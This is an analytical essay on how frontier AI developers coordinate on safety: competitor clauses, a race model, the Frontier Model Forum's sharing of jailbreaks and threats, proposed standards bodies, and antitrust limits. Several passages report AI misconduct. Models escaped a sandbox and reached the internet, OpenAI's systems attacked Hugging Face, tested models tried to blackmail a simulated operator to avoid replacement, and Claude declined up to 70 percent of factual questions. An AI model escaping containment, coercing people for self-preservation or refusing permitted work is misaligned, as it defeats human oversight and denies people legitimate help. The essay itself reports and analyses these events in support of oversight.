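The rules also respond differently to newcomers. A fourth developer with safeguards at 2 would pull the relaxing group down to 2, while a matching group would stay at 8 and the newcomer would rise to 8 if it adopted the same rule. OpenAI's condition that it must keep stronger safeguards than the careless rival limits the damage, but a company at 8 could still fall to just above 4 if that rival were at 4.

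Supporters of relaxing can reply that the floor was already at 4 before anyone moved. If a terrorist can get the same help from the weakest model, stronger filters on the other two achieve little. That reply works when an attacker can choose the least protected model and the models are equally capable, but it fails when each model is a separate source of danger. For example, two systems that each sabotage their own developer's research are worse than one. The nonprofit SaferAI has warned more generally against measuring a company's risk relative to its rivals'.

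In practice, matching would not lead to 8 as neatly as in the example. Anthropic's clause excuses the company from safeguards that would burden it more than its competitor, and outsiders have no common scale for comparing safeguards. A company could sincerely believe it had matched a rival and still be at 6.

### When knowing more about rivals adds risk

Clauses like Anthropic's work better when companies know a lot about each other, but an older model of a technology race suggests that some of this knowledge is dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a randomly drawn skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its progress equals skill minus safety. The team with the most progress wins outright. Its chance of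 causing a disaster is 1 minus its safety level, and a disaster is worth nothing to anyone. The teams may also dislike each other, which lowers the value they place on a rival's safe victory.

More information about skill raises the risk of disaster in a hypothetical race between two teams that each consider the other's victory as bad as a disaster. Skill ranges evenly from 0 to 4. If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, both choose full safety and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own skill, the risk is about 8 percent. If each also knows the other's, it rises to about 23 percent.

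A team that doesn't know where either team stands expects skill to settle the race most of the time, so it would lose more than it gained by cutting safety. Once both teams can see that the race is close, the team behind has nothing to lose by dropping every precaution. The leader can then stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster.

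If the teams dislike each other less and differ little in skill, the most dangerous case can be the one where each team knows only its own skill. Complete ignorance is still the safest case in these examples, but it is not possible for AI developers, because their models are compared on public benchmarks.

Some of the model's assumptions also fit real developers poorly. Real developers release many AI models rather than racing for one prize, can change course, and sometimes make agreements. The teams in the model also learn about each other's skill but not about each other's safeguards. That distinction matters for competitor clauses because proof that a rival has strong safeguards could reassure a company in the first two-firm game, while news that the same rival is only weeks behind could push the company to cut corners. Developers might therefore do better to share evidence about their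 safeguards than details of how fast they are progressing, though a thorough safety report tends to contain some of both.

### Who slowed down in 2026

Developers slowed down in 2026, but apparently not because a competitor clause required it. Altman said that an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems had forced the company to pause training, Axios reported in July. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

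Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such changes of pace were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions. Ten days later, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Agreeing on a slower pace is harder than endorsing one, partly for legal reasons. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver so that American companies could coordinate.

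On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down on its own. It had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects that included alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable.

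The delay is in tension with the argument behind version 3.0, because Anthropic had said that it could not commit to the strictest safeguards alone and then accepted a competitive disadvantage alone. The two positions are compatible if the disadvantage is small enough. Six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months, which is why Amodei called the delay very substantial. But a developer that wants to find out whether rivals will respond gives up much less with a short delay than with an open-ended promise to stop.

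Critics thought the waiting periods would slow AI development too little. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and that the 60-day wait Amodei proposed for the whole industry would delay it by 126. The effect is small because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

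No rival appears to have announced a matching delay in the days after Anthropic's. OpenAI responded within hours with an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up. A few days is too short to judge whether anyone will follow Anthropic, and OpenAI could fairly say that it had already slowed down. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) dates a delay in training OpenAI's most powerful models to September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI's competitor clause gives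 it no reason to match Anthropic's delay, because the clause deals only with rivals that do less.

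## Sharing information through an industry forum

Competitor clauses depend on what developers know about each other, and published policies leave out much of the information that would help. A company that finds a way to break a safeguard has good reason not to publish the method while its rivals' models have the same weakness. Since March 2025, six large American companies have had an agreement to share such findings privately through the Frontier Model Forum.

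### The Forum and its members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum in July 2023. The joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, gave it a broad set of goals that included applications such as early cancer detection. Its work has since narrowed to the three mandates in the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*: identifying best practices, advancing the science of AI safety, and helping companies and governments share information. The Forum focuses on severe threats, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

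Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024. Two years later it still had the same six members, according to its executive director's testimony to a US House subcommittee (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). xAI, Nvidia and all the Chinese developers are still not members.

The Forum admits companies that can build or deploy frontier models at scale, have a track record on safety and intend to contribute. It defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models, would probably meet that definition, so a lack of capability probably does not explain why no Chinese company is a member.

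Members fund the Forum through fees. Its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Each member has one seat on the board, and at least four of the six people in those seats work in policy or public affairs. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and its mandates don't include inspecting or punishing members. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning a separate standards body.

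The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund much larger than the Forum's own budget. The four founders and several philanthropic donors set it up in late 2023. One of its grants supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academics can all use the test, including those who paid nothing towards it, which fits Olson's account of small groups.

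### What the agreement covers

The Forum first tried sharing on a small scale. It alerted researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards) and when OpenAI published reports on malicious users. Members' technical experts and lawyers spent about a year defining what else the companies could exchange, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

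The resulting agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a new jailbreak or a way to corrupt training data.
- Threats are attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them. A company might describe who is behind an attack and what technical traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as helping to develop weapons, attacking computer systems or operating autonomously.

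Only members may receive the information, and they may use it only for certain purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine, including better safeguards, safety tests and plans for responding to incidents. For instance, a company that learns of a jailbreak from a rival's report could generate artificial training examples to teach its own model to resist it, but could not use the report to make its model more competitive.

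The Forum says that its legal and technical systems keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It has said little about how they do so, and has not publicly explained which employees see a report, whether the sender can choose the recipients, or what happens to a member that misuses what it learns.

Limits on how companies use shared information matter most for capabilities of concern. If a developer warns its rivals that an unreleased model can carry out long cyberattacks unaided, the warning helps them prepare but also reveals how far ahead the developer is. Their executives cannot forget this when they set release schedules. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, such knowledge can lead companies to cut corners. A jailbreak report carries less of this risk because it mainly reveals how a safeguard failed.

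### How shared findings become common practice

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop resources for handling dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a question about how a virus evades the immune system could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack.

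These resources include documents on emerging practices for how models should respond and datasets for testing whether they respond that way. Without a shared standard, each developer has to decide alone which questions are too dangerous to answer, and a determined user can take a refused question to a more permissive model. A shared dataset lets each company test its model on the same examples and see where the model is unusually lax or strict.

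The Forum said it would share more about these resources later in the year. As of September 10, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed no titles about dual-use prompts. Some of the material may be too sensitive to publish, since a list of dangerous questions with good answers would help an attacker. But if it stays unpublished, companies outside the Forum may have no way to adopt the practice.

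Other practices have come out of working groups. Regular meetings of biosafety experts informed a May 2025 brief from the Frontier Model Forum. The brief describes what the Forum called an emerging industry consensus about when a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) addresses the equivalent problem for cyberattacks. All six members name advanced cyber threats as a key risk in their frameworks but have found it hard to set thresholds and develop safeguards.

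A scale for rating jailbreaks shows how quickly one company's idea can reach the whole group. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* dates the first draft to June 30, 2026, when Anthropic proposed grading cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The grade depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Anthropic worked on the draft with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme to give cyber defenders access to advanced models.

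On November 10, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Forum had proposed a similar system, modelled on the one security teams use to rate software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four factors. The Forum therefore probably built on Anthropic's draft, though both could have borrowed from computer security.

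A common scale makes shared reports more useful because a company that receives dozens needs to know which to deal with first. Anthropic's version measures what a jailbreak adds beyond the tools already available, so the same jailbreak is rated less serious as other companies' models improve. That makes sense for deciding what to fix today, but it would be a poor way to track the total danger the industry has created.

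### What the public record leaves out

In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum called the first year's results promising and said that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no examples. Its *FMF Information Sharing* page listed three public updates that June, none of which includes the number of items shared, the number of flaws fixed or how long the fixes took. The updates also don't show whether all six companies contribute or one or two supply nearly everything.

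Secrecy is justified for the details of a working jailbreak but harder to justify for totals. If the Forum reported, for example, that members exchanged forty vulnerabilities last year and fixed thirty, attackers would learn almost nothing, but outsiders could begin to judge whether the arrangement works. So far, the only evidence that sharing has raised the minimum standard of safety among members is the Forum's own statement that it has.

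Outsiders also have trouble getting information to the group. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. He runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release, and has personal contacts at others. Even with this access, he finds that companies dispute how serious a flaw is, set their own timetable for dealing with it and do not guarantee that they will act. The Forum could reduce this problem by accepting reports from outside researchers and passing them to every member. Its next priority is instead other frontier companies, and it plans a pilot to let some non-members share information.

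### When a company shares and when it waits

Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn worked out the basic economics of such sharing in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, published in 2003, when the US government was encouraging companies to pool information about computer attacks. In their model, two firms each benefit from part of what the other spends on security. Sharing lets each firm reach the same level of protection for less money, so both spend less, and they can end up either more secure or less secure depending on how far they cut back.

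Suppose two developers each want $12 million worth of safety testing, and half of what one learns is useful to the other. Without sharing, each spends $12 million. With sharing, each can spend $8 million and get another $4 million worth of findings from its rival. But if one company stops sharing, the other must spend $12 million again. If the other keeps sharing, the company that stopped receives $6 million worth of findings and needs to spend only $6 million. Each company would therefore prefer to receive findings without sharing its own, but if both do this, each spends $12 million again.

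*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, a 2005 paper by Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose, adds competition for customers and reaches a more optimistic conclusion. In their model, better security makes people more willing to buy, and firms that share more information about security also invest more in it. Large firms and firms whose products are close substitutes benefit most from sharing. The leading AI developers reasonably fit this description, since their customers can often switch models within a day.

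The optimistic result assumes that customers reward security. They probably do when someone might steal their data. But few customers benefit directly from a filter that stops strangers from building a biological weapon, and some will find it a nuisance because it also blocks legitimate questions. The 2003 model therefore seems to fit catastrophic misuse better, and companies will be tempted to let others do the searching.

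Companies have several reasons to share. A jailbreak often works on more than one company's model, and a rival's accident can damage everyone's reputation, as Barnett and King found in the chemical industry. The Forum is also small enough for members to notice if one never contributes. But a report may embarrass the company that sends it or expose it to legal claims, and the agreement is voluntary.

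Sharing findings has an advantage that sharing a method, such as a common test dataset, does not. If three developers search for a hazard in different ways and warn each other, all three benefit when any one of them finds it. The advantage shrinks if companies respond to sharing by searching less, as the 2003 model predicts they will.

### Cooperation against model copying

The most visible use of the Forum's channel concerns adversarial distillation, which threatens its members' income. In distillation, a "student" model learns to reproduce the abilities of a "teacher" model by training on its outputs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as a cheap and efficient way to transfer skills, and developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Adversarial distillation is done without permission from the teacher model's developer, sometimes on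 an industrial scale.

On April 6, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced plans to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank. They planned to jointly detect such attempts through the Forum and report them publicly.

Free riding is a smaller problem with model copying than with jailbreaks. A copier that OpenAI blocks can open accounts with Anthropic or Google the next day, so each company's records are more useful when combined with the others'. None of the three gains much from letting a rival be copied, because the copy will compete with all of them. A list of suspicious accounts also reveals little about how to build a better model.

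City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* presents the effort mainly as a defence of the companies' commercial edge against cheaper Chinese models. Meserole also made a safety argument to Congress. Distillation transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards, he said, so malicious users can exploit those abilities if the copier releases the new model openly. Foreign governments could also use the copied abilities in cyberattacks on the United States. An analysis in Just Security similarly combines concern about Chinese military use with the complaint that copiers avoid the costs of computing, engineering and safety.

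The safety argument is sound but incomplete. A developer that copies a model can add its own safeguards, and users can often remove the safeguards from an open-weight model no matter how its developer trained it. Much of the danger Meserole describes therefore comes from releasing the weights, although distillation adds to it by making powerful open models available sooner.

The usual line between acceptable and unacceptable distillation is also commercial. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate that people largely see researchers' use of the technique as legitimate if they are not trying to build models that compete commercially with the original. A test based on safety would depend on whether the copy was dangerous, regardless of whether it took customers from OpenAI or anyone intended to sell it.

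The cooperation shows that fierce competitors can exchange sensitive information when all of them stand to lose money, but it is weaker evidence that they will when only the public is at risk. The companies also face legal uncertainty, and Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allows them to share, especially about distillation.

### Testing each other's models

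OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct exchange in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings on August 27.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mostly in simulated situations. It checked whether they would flatter users, help with harmful requests, or try to avoid shutdown or undermine oversight. It found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about biological weapons and terrorist attacks. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being replaced.

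OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed instructions in the right order of priority, resisted jailbreaks, avoided false statements, and schemed against their operators. The Claude models were good at protecting their confidential instructions but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. In one set of factual tests, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's models declined far fewer but got more wrong.

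Exchanges like this can reveal blind spots because each model undergoes tests that its developer did not design. They also produce public results that name the companies, unlike the Forum's private channel. The companies warned against treating the results as a strict comparison, since each knew its own models much better than its rival's. All the models were already on sale, so a bad result could not have delayed a launch.

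Commercial rivalry complicated even this small exercise. In early August, before the results came out, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. Neither company seems to have published a second round. Outside evaluators have since done some of the same work, including METR, in an early 2026 exercise with four developers.

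### Why sharing is different from reporting

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing, such as telling rivals about a danger, is continuous and usually voluntary, and it goes in several directions. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after a specific event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it.

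The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems would call for response, reporting and sharing. OpenAI would respond by stopping the systems and repairing the damage. It would report what had happened to the authorities, so that they could investigate or warn others. It could also share how the systems had escaped its controls, so that other developers could check their own controls.

The Forum deals only with information sharing, and in May 2026 it told a workshop at NIST (2026), the US standards agency, that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. It does want governments that require such reporting to define precisely what companies must report, because vague definitions would produce a flood of minor notices and inconsistent data. It also wants deadlines that leave time to find the cause, and it thinks voluntary channels are generally better for near misses, where something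 went wrong without serious harm. Aviation collects near-miss reports on a large scale.

The Forum's main worry is that sharing information about a problem could trigger a duty to report it to regulators, which would lead companies to share less. This concern is reasonable, but also convenient for the Forum's members. Near misses are often the best early evidence of a serious weakness, and if companies discuss them only in private, neither regulators nor the public will know how often they happen.

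A law can avoid most of this conflict by making the duty to report depend on the incident, so that telling rivals neither creates the duty nor satisfies it. California's Senate Bill 53 does roughly this by requiring large developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, whatever they have told each other.

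## A joint standards body and the limits set by competition law

The Frontier Model Forum lets its members exchange findings but cannot make them act on what they learn. During 2026, three of its founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, began planning a second organisation, a self-regulatory body. An industry funds or runs such a body, which sets rules for its members and may inspect or punish them. Because the new body's members would be competitors, antitrust law (the American name for competition law) would limit what they could agree on.

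### From a federal plan to a private one

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed the body on July 14, 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wanted a US organisation under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

The body would define frontier models by setting minimum scores on a list of benchmarks, which it would update as the technology advanced. Developers would voluntarily submit models that met these scores for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

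The tests would check for dangerous skill in cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Developers would help write the tests at first. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to pass without making it safer. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough, a power that raises the hardest legal questions.

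In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said talks with the administration were encouraging and hoped the body would be working before the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, endorsed the idea within a week. But the heads of the three leading developers had different institutions in mind. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a release. Altman wanted a body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

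*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) reports that the White House reviewed a version of Hassabis's plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

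The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* dates the three companies' discussions to before Amodei's public call for a slowdown on September 12. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15. On September 24, The Information reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

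They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Stan noted that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. It was also unclear which other developers could join and how much say they would have. It appears not to have launched by early December.

A joint body's ability to set a minimum safety standard depends heavily on its membership. A body with only three members could not bind the other seventeen or so developers, including those with the weakest safeguards, but admitting them would give a vote to the companies most likely to favor lenient rules.

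### What FINRA has and the plan lacks

Both the July proposal and the September plan take the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private non-profit that regulates American brokerage firms and is funded by its members' fees. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), its main jobs are to write and enforce rules, watch the markets for manipulation and insider trading, license the people who sell securities, and resolve disputes.

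FINRA can do all this because Congress passed a law in 1938 that allowed brokers to form associations to regulate them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. A firm that trades securities with the public now generally has to belong to FINRA, so expulsion would put most firms out of business. FINRA can also fine a firm, suspend a broker or ban one for life. The firm or broker can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

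The SEC also has to approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect. In 2024, a federal appeals court found in a case brought by Alpine Securities that FINRA probably could not expel a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body would otherwise be using government power without government oversight.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's July proposal | Standards Authority, as of September |
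|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Fees from members | Mostly from industry | Not announced |
| Government supervision | SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Duty to take part | Yes, by law | Voluntary at first, then a condition of deployment in the US | None in law |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions, expulsion | Could keep a model off the US market | Not set out |
| Board | Majority from outside the industry | Includes independent experts | Not announced |

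Supervision is the most important gap, because the power to punish depends on it. A developer that dislikes a ruling from a purely private body can resign and go on selling its models. The body could withdraw the developer's certificate, but that would hurt the developer only if customers, insurers or the public cared about certification.

Even a faithful copy of FINRA would face problems that don't arise in overseeing brokers. Nguyen and colleagues point out that testing a frontier model could easily produce a national security secret, which no FINRA examination has ever done. An organisation with early access to every leading model would also be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. There is no settled science of testing such models either, so a certificate may mean little, especially if the model changes a month later.

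They also worry about the influence of industry funding. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the ratings turned out to be far too generous. FINRA relies on its outside majority to guard against this kind of influence, although critics fear that the outsiders can come to share the industry's view. Nguyen and colleagues would go further and bar companies from funding the work of defining "safe" and "tested". Companies would instead fund shared testing equipment that any evaluator could use. This division seems better than Hassabis's because a developer gains much more by weakening a definition than by improving a computer cluster.

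### A pledge in Washington and advice from London

On September 29, President Trump posted a safety accord signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the name used in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball).

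Each signatory accepts four practices. It should have internal controls that track a model's dangerous abilities, check its alignment and keep it from hacking other systems. A dedicated team should run those controls, and an outside auditor should verify that they work. An independent board committee should read the auditor's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems the auditor finds.

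Several signatories had already adopted several of these practices, as Deutscher notes, so the accord was mostly a record of what the leaders already did. xAI and Nvidia, whose published frameworks were less detailed, probably had to do more to meet it. Microsoft and Amazon were not among the six signatories.

The government announced no way of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters it was a start. The companies' representatives are to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, much the same job three of the companies had just planned to give the Standards Authority.

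These meetings do not supply the missing supervision. In early October, Trump named four officials to lead what he calls the Super Intelligence Force. They include Jay Clayton, who oversaw FINRA as chair of the SEC, and Andrew Ferguson, who enforced antitrust law as chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a post Trump gave him in 2025. But the group has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

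The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is also trying to shape the technical content of shared practice without mandating it. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on October 12, 2026, sets out the practices and controls the institute considers most urgent. The institute has tested frontier models for three years, and it now sees risks emerging earlier, while a model is still in development. It wants to work with developers and others on best practices that formal technical standards could later draw on.

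The institute's record suggests that a public body can do this work well. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with recruiting top specialists for less than companies pay. But the institute cannot legally require a company to hand over a model, so it depends on the goodwill of the developers it examines. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that its early access has been under threat.

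A government adviser has one legal advantage over an industry body. A company that follows the institute's advice on its own has not agreed on anything with its rivals.

### Who should write the rules

In late 2026, the case for self-regulation rested partly on the lack of better alternatives. Trump opposed federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technology had made Congress's earlier AI principles obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach, according to Duball. A private body could start work in the meantime. If its tests worked well, lawmakers could later require them, much as California did with safety frameworks.

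Companies also have the staff and computers needed to test frontier models. Nguyen and colleagues observe that expertise in this testing has increasingly moved into the private sector. Hassabis wants to revise the tests about every quarter at first, which would be difficult for an agency that has to consult the public each time it changes a rule. An industry body could also share a good test with members that would never have paid to develop it.

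Critics doubt that the companies would use these advantages against their own interests. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. The same month, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its systems attacked Hugging Face, and that executives had pressed for faster testing. A company that overrules its own experts may well overrule a body it helps to fund and can leave. The chemical industry's joint programme is a discouraging precedent because it did more for share prices than for pollution.

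Another objection is that such a body would be used against competitors. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepted that AI needs guardrails but complained about who writes them, who gets to take part and whose interests they protect.

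Gomez has an interest in the outcome. Cohere's framework was among the thinnest in METR's comparison, so the leaders' standards would probably require more changes at Cohere than at most companies. But his questions are fair, and rules can shut out rivals even when nobody intends them to.

One way a standard can disadvantage smaller companies is through the cost of compliance. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $100 million. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most startups. But a startup would lose the exemption once it caught up with the leaders, which is when it would threaten them most.

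Rules written for closed models could also exclude open-weight ones. Hassabis proposes that developers help fix critical vulnerabilities found after release. A developer that runs a closed model on its own servers can patch it the same day, but one that has published the weights can't change the copies people have already downloaded. A strict duty to fix released models would therefore amount to a ban on open weights. That might be justified for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but it would be a pretext if the main objection to the model were its low price.

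The seats that Hassabis offers to open-source representatives would help if they came with enough votes to affect decisions. A government could also license several competing bodies, so that a company treated unfairly by one could turn to another. But the bodies might then compete for members by being lenient.

### What US law allows competitors to agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as those between competitors to fix prices. They judge most others by the rule of reason, deciding whether the agreement does more harm than good to competition. Whoever challenges the agreement must first show harm, such as higher prices or fewer products. The companies must then show a benefit to competition. If they do, the challenger can still win by proving that the companies could have achieved the same benefit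 with a less restrictive agreement.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, so Anthropic needed nobody's permission when it delayed its next model on its own in November. A competitor clause that a company writes for itself is also legally much safer than a joint promise with the same content, although secret talks between the companies about their clauses could turn those clauses into an agreement.

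Exchanging safety information carries the least legal risk. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and a report about a new jailbreak is very similar. The legal risk grows when the exchange lets companies predict each other's commercial plans. A developer that warns its rivals about an unreleased model should leave out the launch date and the price.

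Setting a standard is riskier, because a standard decides which products people can sell. The Supreme Court's leading case on the abuse of standard-setting is Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988). The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980, its members were to vote on whether to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in a building. Steel producers feared losing sales, so they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

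Companies may lobby lawmakers together even when they aim to hurt a competitor. The steel maker Allied Tube argued that this freedom covered the vote because governments relied on the code. The Court disagreed because the association was an unelected private body whose members had money at stake. The justices accepted that private safety standards can greatly benefit buyers, but only if the process relies on expert judgement and prevents companies with a stake in the result from biasing it.

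Under this ruling, an AI standards body would need to publish its reasons, give outsiders a real vote and hear appeals. Under a 2004 law, a standards organisation that loses an antitrust case pays only actual damages, instead of the usual triple damages, if it has notified the authorities and its procedures are open and balanced and allow appeals. This limit does not cover the companies that take part.

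Punishing a company requires even more care. In Silver v. New York Stock Exchange (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas securities dealer without telling him why or giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court held the exchange liable, partly because the SEC had no power to review the order. In 1975, the Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the same exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC actively supervised them. By giving up federal oversight, the Standards Authority would lose both the power to compel anyone and some of this legal protection.

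Agreeing to slow down carries the most antitrust risk of the three acts. Suppose three developers have new models ready in March and agree not to release them before June. Customers would go three months without better products and the competition between them, which is close to the kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent.

The developers would want to answer that an earlier release could kill people. The Supreme Court rejected this kind of argument in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless design, and so to unsafe bridges and buildings. The Court held that the rule of reason does not allow a defense based on the claim that competition itself is harmful. Congress had chosen competition, and anyone who wanted an exception had to ask Congress.

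Developers can still defend a safety rule that makes competition work better. Businesses may refuse to buy AI agents until they can tell reliable ones from reckless ones, and a common test would help them choose. That argument suits a rule such as "no release until the model passes this test", because each company can release its model as soon as it passes. The argument is weaker for a fixed release date, which would make a company with an excellent model wait as long as one with a dangerous model. Hassabis's 30-day review falls between the two, and his coordinated slowdown would almost certainly need government backing.

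### Two lessons from carmakers

Judges have reason to be suspicious when competitors cite a public benefit to justify working together. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and the four largest American carmakers over their joint work on pollution controls. The companies had agreed in the 1950s to share their patents and research on these controls. According to the government, they had also agreed that none of them would install the equipment before the others.

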